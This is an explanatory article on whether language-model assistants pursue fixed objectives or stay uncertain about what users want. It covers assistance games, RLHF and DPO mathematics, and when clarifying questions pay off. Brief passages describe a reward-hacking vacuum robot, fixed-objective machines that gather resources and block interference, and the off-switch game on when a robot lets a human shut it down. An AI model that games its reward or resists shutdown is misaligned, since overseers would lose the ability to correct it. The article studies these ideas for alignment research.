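# Whether large language model assistants are uncertain about their objectives or pursue fixed ones

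## Fixed objectives, uncertain objectives and how assistants are trained

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use such a model to reply to messages, and agents use one to run programs, search the web or edit files on someone's behalf. People seldom put everything they want into a request to these systems. Someone who asks for a shorter version of a letter has probably not said which paragraphs matter or whether the tone may change. How a system fills such gaps depends on its objective, meaning whatever its choices are directed at.

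Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, sorts AI designs by how they treat the objective. In a fixed-objective design, the machine receives a complete objective and maximizes it. He instead recommends designs with objective uncertainty, in which the machine treats what people want as unknown when deciding how to act. He expects capable machines with fixed objectives to escape human control, and machines with objective uncertainty to defer to people.

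Developers train language-model assistants in large part on human judgments about which of two replies is better. They do not write a complete objective into the assistant or give it a list of things a user might want with a probability for each, so at first sight assistants fit neither of Russell's designs. Researchers disagree about which design they resemble, or whether they resemble either.

### Fixed objectives and Russell's objection

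In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the fixed-objective design the "standard model" of AI because nearly the whole field developed around it. A problem-solving program receives a goal and a penalty for each step, and finds the sequence of steps that reaches the goal with the smallest total penalty. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, which is a rule that scores each outcome or action, with higher scores being better. It learns by trial and error a policy (a rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Since the 1980s, AI researchers have built systems that handle uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions, but Russell complains that they kept assuming the machine knows the objective perfectly.

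*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells an example from Russell's textbook in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the action of cleaning up dirt. The policy that earns the most reward is to dump the dirt back out and clean it up again, indefinitely. The robot is working properly, but the designer wanted a clean floor and rewarded the act of cleaning instead, so a more capable robot would only repeat the cycle faster.

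That particular reward function is easy to fix by rewarding a clean floor instead, but Russell objects that the fix does not generalize. He argues that outside artificial settings such as chess, people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly. Mistakes also do more harm as machines become more capable, since a very capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to gather resources and to block anyone who might interfere. His objection rests on a judgment, not a theorem, about how hard it is to write objectives down. He accepts fixed objectives where people can fully specify what they want, as in a board game, and treats this as a special case of his own proposal.

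The proposal rests on three principles, which Russell set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

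"Behaviour" is broad here. Russell counts commands, requests and even inaction as evidence, so a typed message to an assistant qualifies.

This design also has a fixed part, its first principle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that their robot always has the "fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", but it has to learn what that reward is. In their example, a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, and should not end up wanting coffee itself. So finding that a system has some constant aim would not settle which design it follows, because what it does could still depend on a person whose wishes it has yet to learn.

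Russell accepts that uncertainty about the objective makes no practical difference if a machine can never learn more about which of several objectives is right. Such a machine can replace them all with their average and behave exactly as before. If it can receive further evidence about the true objective, however, the average no longer gives the right behaviour. He therefore sees the main difference between the two designs as the flow of information about preferences at "run-time", while the machine is at work.

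### Assistance games

The mathematical version of the proposal is the assistance game, a model of a human and a machine who share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The game has these parts:

- a set of world states $S$;
- two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the robot, and a rule for how the state changes once both have acted;
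- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters $\theta$, which encode what the human wants. The human observes the actual $\theta$ and the robot does not;
- one reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, whose value both players receive;
- a starting probability distribution over states and parameters, known to both, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

Both players try to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although the game's definition includes neither activity.

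In an example from the same paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. If it had to act on that alone, it would make 50 of each, because that is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, while 90 of either item would be worth 45 on average. A machine with $\theta$ fixed at one half would do the same, as the averaging argument implies.

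If the human now makes two paperclips, the robot's belief, its probability distribution over what the human might want, shifts to values of $\theta$ above one half. The average $\theta$ rises to 0.75, so 90 paperclips are now worth 67.5 in expectation, and the robot makes those. A machine with $\theta$ fixed at one half would still make 50 of each after watching the human.

The human can also do better than act as if she were alone. A person with $\theta = 0.52$ slightly prefers paperclips, so making two of them is worth 1.04 to her, while making one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an expert who acts as if alone generally does not give the robot the best demonstration, and designers should expect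 users to act differently.

With two players, each one's best policy depends on the other's, which makes the game hard to analyse. The difficulty eases if the designer fixes a model of the human. Such a model, $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, gives the probability of each human action in each state for each possible $\theta$. The human's moves then become part of the robot's surroundings, much like weather, except that they depend on a quantity the robot cannot see. That leaves one decision-maker and a hidden variable, a type of problem known as a partially observable Markov decision process. After each human action the robot revises its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule,

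$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta),$$

and then chooses the action with the best expected result, counting what it stands to learn later. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit this reduction to earlier work by Shah and colleagues and call the resulting problem an assistance POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved a related result that does not fix the human's policy beforehand. They imagine a coordinator who picks both policies, and show that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. Everything the robot needs to remember about the human's wishes fits into that one distribution.

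The best-known consequence is that a machine unsure of its objective can have reason to let a human switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. They prove that a robot unsure whether its plan is good or bad for the human does best to wait, provided the human is rational and stops only harmful plans. The advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. If the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, acting at once yields 2 on average and waiting yields 6. If the probability is 0.99, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9.

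The proviso about the human matters because, as the same paper points out, a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler on board. A wrong model of a competent adult can also do damage. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot and a human who build one of two shapes out of blocks. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, but it interprets each of the human's moves as if she were working alone. At one point, her most informative move has probability one under the shape she wants and one half under the other. If the robot's prior belief in the right shape is $b$, that move raises it to $2b/(1+b)$, which is still below one half whenever $b$ is under one third. In that case the robot completes the wrong shape, and no move available to her can prevent it, even though the robot is genuinely uncertain and follows the evidence.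 The paper's remedy is a robot that expects people to choose moves partly for what the moves convey.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe exact solutions to assistance games as intractable in general, and before 2025 most experiments used around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained an assistant for a building game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of an assistance game.

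### How developers make an assistant

The assistants people use were developed with a different method. In *Post-mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper, 7 Years Later*, Lawrence Chan, who worked on an early extension of assistance games, writes that by 2022 the default in AI was to train a network to predict human preferences and then use reinforcement learning to optimize for its predictions. He calls this much cruder than what he and his colleagues had proposed, since no human acts alongside the machine. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models.

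Developers now build an assistant in stages. During pretraining, a network learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting model, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, warns that a base model "does not answer you". Given a question, it may produce an answer, or five more questions like those on an exam paper. Pretraining text contains plenty of evidence about what people want and how they ask for it, but at this stage the network has no particular person to help.

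In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good replies by continuing its training on requests paired with suitable responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents a full training sequence, describes the method as the same next-token prediction applied to a different kind of text. The model learns to answer requests, and it also picks up other habits from the example replies, including how often their writers replied with a question.

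Preference training then adjusts the model using judgments about which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, people first compare replies. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which reply people would prefer. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable while limiting how far the model can drift. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an alternative that takes less computation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

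The human judgments used to train an assistant may not have been collected for that training run. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, gathers no new human labels. It uses an existing reward model to score the new model's replies to open-ended requests, where no program could check the answer. Other developers still collect their own judgments. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection". According to the same document, training after pretraining aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a written constitution.

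The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human judgment with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task, and the program checks whether the answer matches or the tests pass. In the sequence that *OLMo-Detect* documents, the tasks are two collections of mathematics problems and a set of instructions that a rule can verify. Of all the stages, this one looks most like Russell's standard model, because someone writes the reward rule in advance and it stays the same no matter who later asks for help with such a problem. The stage is also becoming more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, and to extra computation during use.

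Compared with an assistance game, this process seems to use evidence from the wrong people, collected at the wrong time. In the game, $\theta$ belongs to the person the robot is helping, and the robot gets evidence about it while it works. In training, the judgments come from annotators, or from a network that stands in for them, and developers finish collecting them before the user types anything. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that RLHF does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals.

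However, a user's message is itself run-time evidence about what that user wants, and the model's reply depends on it. A system can use such evidence well without an explicit table of probabilities. For his early project, Chan used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to assist simulated humans whose preferences the networks could not observe. The networks kept track of the hidden information implicitly, without a programmed belief, and in some of the test environments a conventional solver confirmed that their policies were optimal. Russell, who in 2022 placed almost all current AI systems within the standard model, said in a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, that large language models do not optimize a fixed objective. The question is then whether a trained assistant that receives a request is still uncertain about what the user wants, in a way that further evidence could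 change, or whether training has already fixed an answer.

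## What would show that an assistant is uncertain about its objective

Suppose a programmer types "delete the old database" to an assistant that can run commands on her company's servers. The assistant might delete something immediately or ask a question first. Neither response would show whether it is uncertain about its objective in Russell's sense, because it could ask out of trained habit, and an assistant with doubts about its objective could still have good reason to go ahead.

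### Four things an assistant could be unsure about

The programmer's request leaves room for four kinds of doubt:

1. The facts. Some program may still be reading from the database.
2. The meaning of the request. The servers may hold two databases that she could call old.
3. What she wants beyond the request. She may want a backup first, or she may only care about a smaller storage bill.
4. The standard for judging conduct. The database may hold other people's records, and the assistant may be unsure how much their interests should count against hers.

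An assistant's question to the user can come from a gap in its knowledge and have nothing to do with what the user wants. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) separates two reasons why a model's answers to the same question vary. The question may have several plausible readings, in which case the model should ask the user which one is right, or the model may be producing inconsistent facts, in which case it should decline to answer. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), language models, particularly the weaker ones, tended to mistake missing evidence for an ambiguous query. For example, one model had retrieved documents about the wrong singer and asked the user to change the query.

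A clear request can also leave out much of what the person wants. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the example "book a flight to London", which omits the budget, the departure time and any tolerance for layovers. A request may also conflict with earlier evidence about the person. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine a traveller, Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually preferred cheaper ones. Her options range from a nine-hour flight for $1 to a one-hour flight for $9. They argue that an assistant should treat every trade-off between her stated and past preferences as possible, and check with her before booking. This kind of doubt, about what the person wants, is the closest to the hidden $\theta$ of an assistance game.

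Doubt about the standard of conduct is harder to detect, and the user's answer may not resolve it. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) presented 28 language models with moral scenarios that offered two actions. In the ambiguous scenarios, most of the models showed high uncertainty about which action to prefer, while some clearly favoured one. Uncertainty was measured by how likely a model was to choose each action, so a model that chose at random would also score as highly uncertain. Russell's proposal does not need this kind of doubt, because his first principle already fixes the standard.

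### Where the uncertainty could sit

A designer who is unsure what users want can still write one reward function and train a machine to maximize it. The machine then has a fixed objective, and the designer's doubts don't affect what it does.

The uncertainty could instead be in the learned reward. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) gave a system 1 point for naming a handwritten digit correctly and nothing for a wrong answer. Another action, which they describe as asking for help, always earned 0.25 points. They then showed the system pictures of clothing. A policy that relied on a single learned reward network asked for help less than 2% of the time, because it guessed whenever the network predicted a high enough reward for any one of the ten digits. They also trained many networks on the same digits and looked for a policy that did well under the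 worst of 20 sampled networks. When they computed this policy for one picture at a time, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 2% of the digits. It asked more often about clothing because the networks' reward predictions differed more for those pictures than for digits.

Developers could use such a group of reward models in preference training. The resulting assistant might be more careful, but the uncertainty would be about annotators' ratings, not the current user's wishes.

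Training may give an assistant a tendency to ask or hedge in certain situations. That tendency is stored in weights that are the same for every user and normally stay fixed during a conversation. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a model of this kind that was trained to ask questions. The model responds to the conversation so far but keeps no explicit belief about what the user means.

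The remaining possibility is that the system forms and revises a belief during one conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that lists several possible intentions, gives each a weight and updates the list as messages arrive. This matches Russell's requirement that information about preferences reach the machine at run-time. An ordinary assistant has no such list, but it might do something equivalent inside its network, as the small networks in Chan's early project did. Outside observers then have to infer from its behaviour whether it has such a belief.

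### When a question is worth asking

Whether an assistant asks a question tells us about its uncertainty only if we know when an uncertain assistant should ask. Decision theory's standard answer is based on the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns some fact first. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites early definitions of it by Schlaifer, Raiffa and Howard from the 1950s and 1960s.

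Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest reading of the request. Carrying out the right reading is worth $V$, acting on a wrong one loses $L$, and a question costs $c$, mostly in the user's time and attention. Suppose also that the user's answer settles the matter. If the assistant acts at once, the expected result is

$$pV-(1-p)L.$$

If it asks first, the result is $V-c$. Asking is better when $V-c$ is larger, which simplifies to

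$$(1-p)(V+L) > c.$$

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the total loss from a mistake, since a wrong act both incurs $L$ and forgoes $V$.

Suppose the assistant thinks it 70% likely that "the old database" means last year's customer records, with $V=10$ and $c=4$. If deleting the wrong database does no harm beyond failing to do the job, then $L=0$ and the left side is $0.3\times10=3$. This is less than 4, so the assistant should act. If deleting the wrong one destroys data worth 10, then $L=10$ and the left side is $0.3\times20=6$, so it should ask. The assistant is equally unsure in both cases, so a rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 80%" would make it ask both times. Dong and colleagues object to confidence thresholds because such thresholds ignore the stakes.

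Many mistakes are repairable. Suppose the programmer will notice a wrong deletion and the assistant can then restore the data and delete the right database. Let $k$ be the total cost of this, including her annoyance and the delay. Acting at once now yields $V$ with probability $p$ and $V-k$ otherwise, so asking is better only when

$$(1-p)k > c.$$

With $p=0.7$ and $c=4$, asking is worthwhile only if the repair costs more than about 13.3. If it costs 10, the assistant should go ahead, even though it should have asked when the same mistake was permanent. This assumes that the user notices the mistake. If she would catch only half of the mistakes and the rest would cost the full 20, a mistake costs 15 on average. The left side then rises to 4.5, which is more than $c$, so the assistant should ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that the assistant also learns what the user wants from a correction,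 so acting can be a way of finding out.

Real answers may settle less than this calculation assumes. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a test of clarification over several turns, counts vague, contradictory or factually wrong replies from users as a source of ambiguity in their own right. The general form of the rule allows for partial answers. If $b$ is the assistant's belief, $U(\theta,a)$ is the worth of action $a$ to a user who wants $\theta$, and $b_y$ is the belief after answer $y$, then a question $q$ is worth

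$$\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b_y}[U(\theta,a)]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}[U(\theta,a)].$$

The first term is the value of the best action after each possible answer, averaged over the answers, and the second is the value of acting now. Dong and colleagues have the assistant ask a question only if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking. *CATWAY* (2026) proves a similar condition for robots that receive unclear instructions.

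Under this formula, a question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still have no value. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that people would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before baking a cake. Learning this would tell the robot more about their preferences but wouldn't affect how it should bake the cake. For a question to be useful, the assistant must also be able to act on the answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to answer an ambiguous question directly unless it could reliably give a different answer under another interpretation.

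*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) mentions that a user's answer can also change what an assistant is authorized to do. An assistant that knows exactly which database the programmer means may still need her permission to delete it. It is then sensible for the assistant to ask "Are you sure?", but asking doesn't show that it is uncertain about what she wants.

### Tests of behaviour

The rule predicts how an uncertain assistant should respond when only one feature of the situation changes. The table starts from the harmful version of the database request.

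| Situation | Expected loss from acting at once | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| $p=0.7$, $V=10$, $L=10$ | 6 | 4 | Ask |
| The request is clearer: $p=0.95$ | 1 | 4 | Act |
| A mistake does no harm: $L=0$ | 3 | 4 | Act |
| The user is hard to reach | 6 | 8 | Act |
| The user will notice and repair costs 10 | 3 | 4 | Act |

An assistant that is uncertain about its objective should therefore ask more often as real ambiguity and the stakes rise, and less often when questions are burdensome or mistakes are easy to correct. It should also act on the answer. If the programmer names the database it thought less likely, it should delete that one. An assistant that asks and then carries out its first guess regardless is not using what she told it about her wishes.

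Whether a request is ambiguous depends on the situation as well as the wording. "Delete the old database" is unclear if the server holds two databases it could refer to and clear if it holds one, so a good test keeps the sentence and changes what is on the server. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) used this method on people. Participants imagined a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to give each of several responses. Other scenarios left open how or when to do something, and some involved mistakes with serious consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

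A little uncertainty raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points. More uncertainty did not raise it further, although it made people less willing to act directly. Higher stakes raised the rating for a question by only about 4.5 points. People were rating imagined scenes, but the results suggest that they fall short of the rule too, so a weak response to stakes would not make an assistant unusual.

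The same researchers asked people to play a bartender whose customer wants to know what drinks there are. When the bartender did not know whether the customer preferred cocktails or soft drinks, people tended to list everything if the menu was short and asked more often if it was long. In the researchers' model of these choices, a question becomes more likely as expected regret grows. Expected regret is the expected loss from acting now instead of with full information, which in the database example is exactly $(1-p)(V+L)$.

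A test for uncertainty that counts only questions would miss other responses to it, such as listing every drink. Assistants have similar options. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a scheduling program for Microsoft Outlook that read an email and tried to open the calendar at the right appointment. If it could not identify the day, it showed the whole week. An assistant unsure whether to delete a database could take it offline instead. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a machine to proceed with its task but pause before any step that would stop it from satisfying preferences it may learn about later.

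### What the tests can and cannot establish

A fixed reward can teach a model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous and to use the replies. Li and colleagues gave their model 0.3 points for asking about a question that their data marked as ambiguous, and deducted 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one. They also rewarded questions whose replies made the correct answer more probable. This scoring rule was complete before training began. It did not account for how much harm a wrong answer would do, so there is little reason to expect the model to ask more when the stakes rise. The tests of stakes and of how hard mistakes are to repair are therefore more informative than a count of questions.

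LookOut estimated the probability that a user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was below a lower threshold, acted if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. The program could compute these thresholds from how good or bad each outcome would be, but Horvitz points out that designers or users can also set them by hand. In that case, the program behaves as if it had weighed the consequences, although a person did so beforehand.

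An assistant's failure to ask questions is equally hard to interpret. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognize an ambiguous request when asked to judge it, but rarely ask about it by default. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical assistant that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The assistant may be overconfident about the diagnosis or may be treating questions as a burden on the patient, and a developer would need a different remedy in each case.

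An assistant might pass every test because it has learned the right response to each kind of situation separately. Vision researchers have the same difficulty with people. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-optimal performance is weak evidence that someone is reasoning with probabilities, because a quite different process can achieve it. They propose testing transfer by changing one part of a familiar task and seeing whether behaviour adjusts without new practice, since someone who has only memorized responses would have to learn again.

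Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Are we really Bayesian?* Participants guessed where a coin had landed in a pond, using the visible splashes and what they had learned about the thrower's accuracy. The researchers then paired a familiar thrower with a spread of splashes that participants had not seen from that thrower. Two groups averaged 0.59 and 0.46 on a scale where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the ideal adjustment.

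Developers could test an assistant in the same way. They might train it on ambiguous file requests where mistakes are harmful and ambiguous travel requests where mistakes are harmless, then give it an ambiguous travel request where a mistake would be expensive. An assistant that tracks ambiguity and stakes separately should ask for clarification at once, while one that has only learned to ask about files will book the trip. Partial success would be hard to judge, given how people performed.

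Another approach is to ask the model for its probabilities and check them against its decisions. Yamin and colleagues ask for the two in separate conversations so that neither answer can influence the other. They require a reported probability to reflect all the relevant information the model has, so that an observer who has the probability learns nothing more about the truth from the model's action. They also require it to guide action, with choices shifting steadily as the probability changes. The first condition is not enough alone, because a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would meet it.

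Researchers also have to assume that the model's preferences depend only on the action and the true state of affairs. Otherwise, they could explain any behaviour by saying that the model valued doing exactly what it did in response to that exact prompt. In medical diagnosis tasks, the models' actions revealed information that their stated probabilities had left out, but the gap was small for the strongest models. Those tasks concerned beliefs about patients, but the same method would work for beliefs about what a user wants, provided that researchers know the true answer.

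A belief inside the network would also have to affect what the system does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games held more accurate beliefs internally than they stated, but often failed to choose the best action given either set of beliefs. Altering the internal states to represent a particular belief changed the models' final choices only weakly.

There is also a mathematical argument that an assistant that performs well enough must have something like a belief. Suppose two conversations are equally common, and the user wants A with probability 0.8 in one and B with probability 0.8 in the other. An assistant that treats them alike will be right half the time however it mixes its choices, while one that tells them apart can be right 80% of the time. If an assistant comes close to 80%, something inside it must distinguish the two conversations. Nayebi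 (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves general results of this form, which hold for imperfect and partly random agents as long as their average performance is close enough to the best possible.

The results apply only to distinctions that the tasks test. If an assistant's training never includes two users who phrase a request the same way but give different signs of what they want, the assistant could do very well in training without any internal state that tracks the difference.

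## What preference training keeps and discards about what people want

Two people can send an assistant the same words and want different things. When developers ask people to compare replies to such a request, the comparisons reflect both wishes, but developers usually pool them without recording for the reward model who made each one. How much of the disagreement remains depends on how training converts the comparisons into scores and the scores into a policy.

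### From votes to a policy

Developers commonly interpret the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is still the usual choice in RLHF according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It assumes that every reply $y$ to a request $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

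The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a reply with a lead of 2 wins 88% of the time.

Nobody can observe these scores, so developers train a reward model $r_\phi$ to estimate them. If $y_w$ is the reply a rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one, training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

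This loss shrinks as the winner's lead grows. Suppose many people compare the same two replies and a share $p$ of them choose the first. The loss is then lowest when the first reply leads by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because that makes the predicted probability equal to $p$. The loss depends only on the lead, so adding 100 to the score of every reply to a request would not change it. Raters who find both replies excellent can make the same choices as raters who find both terrible, and the comparison data would then be identical.

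Developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the same network after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

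With the penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies each reply's reference probability by an exponential factor, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The formula describes what training favours, but it does not establish whether the trained model itself pursues the reward.

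DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearrange the formula to express the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given request, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from another. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

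$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

A reply's implicit score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function, up to differences that don't affect Bradley-Terry preference probabilities. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, DPO and RLHF therefore reach the same policy, and the calculations below apply to both.

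### How a split vote hardens

Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. The reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$. If the reference model was equally likely to give either reply and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy is $\exp(0.405/0.1)$, or about 58, times as likely to give A as B. A user therefore has a 98% chance of receiving A, even though only 60% of raters preferred it.

In general the policy's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$:

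| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | Odds of A over B at $\beta=1$ | Odds at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 |

Disagreement on this scale is common. Korbak and colleagues list two early RLHF projects in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. If annotators in the first project had split by the same ratio on every comparison, 68% agreement would imply an 80/20 split, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Real data mix easy comparisons with hard ones, so some splits were presumably much closer to even.

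Developers often want hardening. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should not assert in half of its answers. Similarly, if 40% of raters missed an error in a proof, nobody wants 40% of users to receive the faulty proof. But a 60/40 split caused by raters' mistakes looks the same in the data as one caused by differences in what people want.

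Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, discusses the second kind of split. She argues that if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training will produce directness for everyone. Her further claim that a pooled reward model cannot tell unanimous agreement from an even split is too strong, because unanimous votes produce a large gap and an even split produces none. But the gap is zero both when all raters are indifferent and when equal numbers hold strong, opposite preferences, so it cannot be used to tell those two cases apart.

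Some information is lost even before this point. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that the usual loss uses the same hard label whether a rater is 51% or 99% confident. More information can be lost afterwards. The formula implies that replies with equal rewards should keep the proportions they had under the reference model, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews work across several domains in which trained policies settled on a few of many equally rewarded solutions.

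### How a clarifying question loses the vote

Now suppose the request has two readings and the assistant can ask which one the user means. Of the raters, 60% have the first reading in mind and 40% the second. They all value the right answer at 10, a clarifying question at 8 and the wrong answer at −10.

| Reply | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer to the first reading | 10 | −10 | 2 |
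| Answer to the second reading | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| Clarifying question | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An assistant that does not know which kind of user it has should ask. Asking scores 2 points less than an immediate right answer, but it avoids a 40% chance of losing 20 points.

When raters vote, though, the majority's answer beats the question by 60 to 40, because the larger group would slightly rather have its answer at once. Both the majority's answer and the question beat the minority's answer by the same margin. Each rater casts one vote, even though a rater in the larger group loses only 2 if the assistant asks and a rater in the smaller group loses 18 if it gives the majority's answer instead. If developers collect all three comparisons equally often and fit the Bradley-Terry model, the majority's answer scores about 0.27 above the question, which scores about 0.27 above the minority's answer. With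 $\beta=0.1$ and a starting policy that gives the three replies equally often, the trained policy gives the majority's answer 93% of the time and asks 6% of the time. Its average value is about 2.4, compared with 8 for always asking.

The answer still beats the question when raters are inconsistent, as real raters are. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with the values in the table, rather than always voting for the reply they value more. A rater in the larger group then picks the answer over the question with probability $\sigma(10-8)=0.88$, and one in the smaller group almost never does. The answer therefore wins about $0.6\times0.88=0.53$ of the votes.

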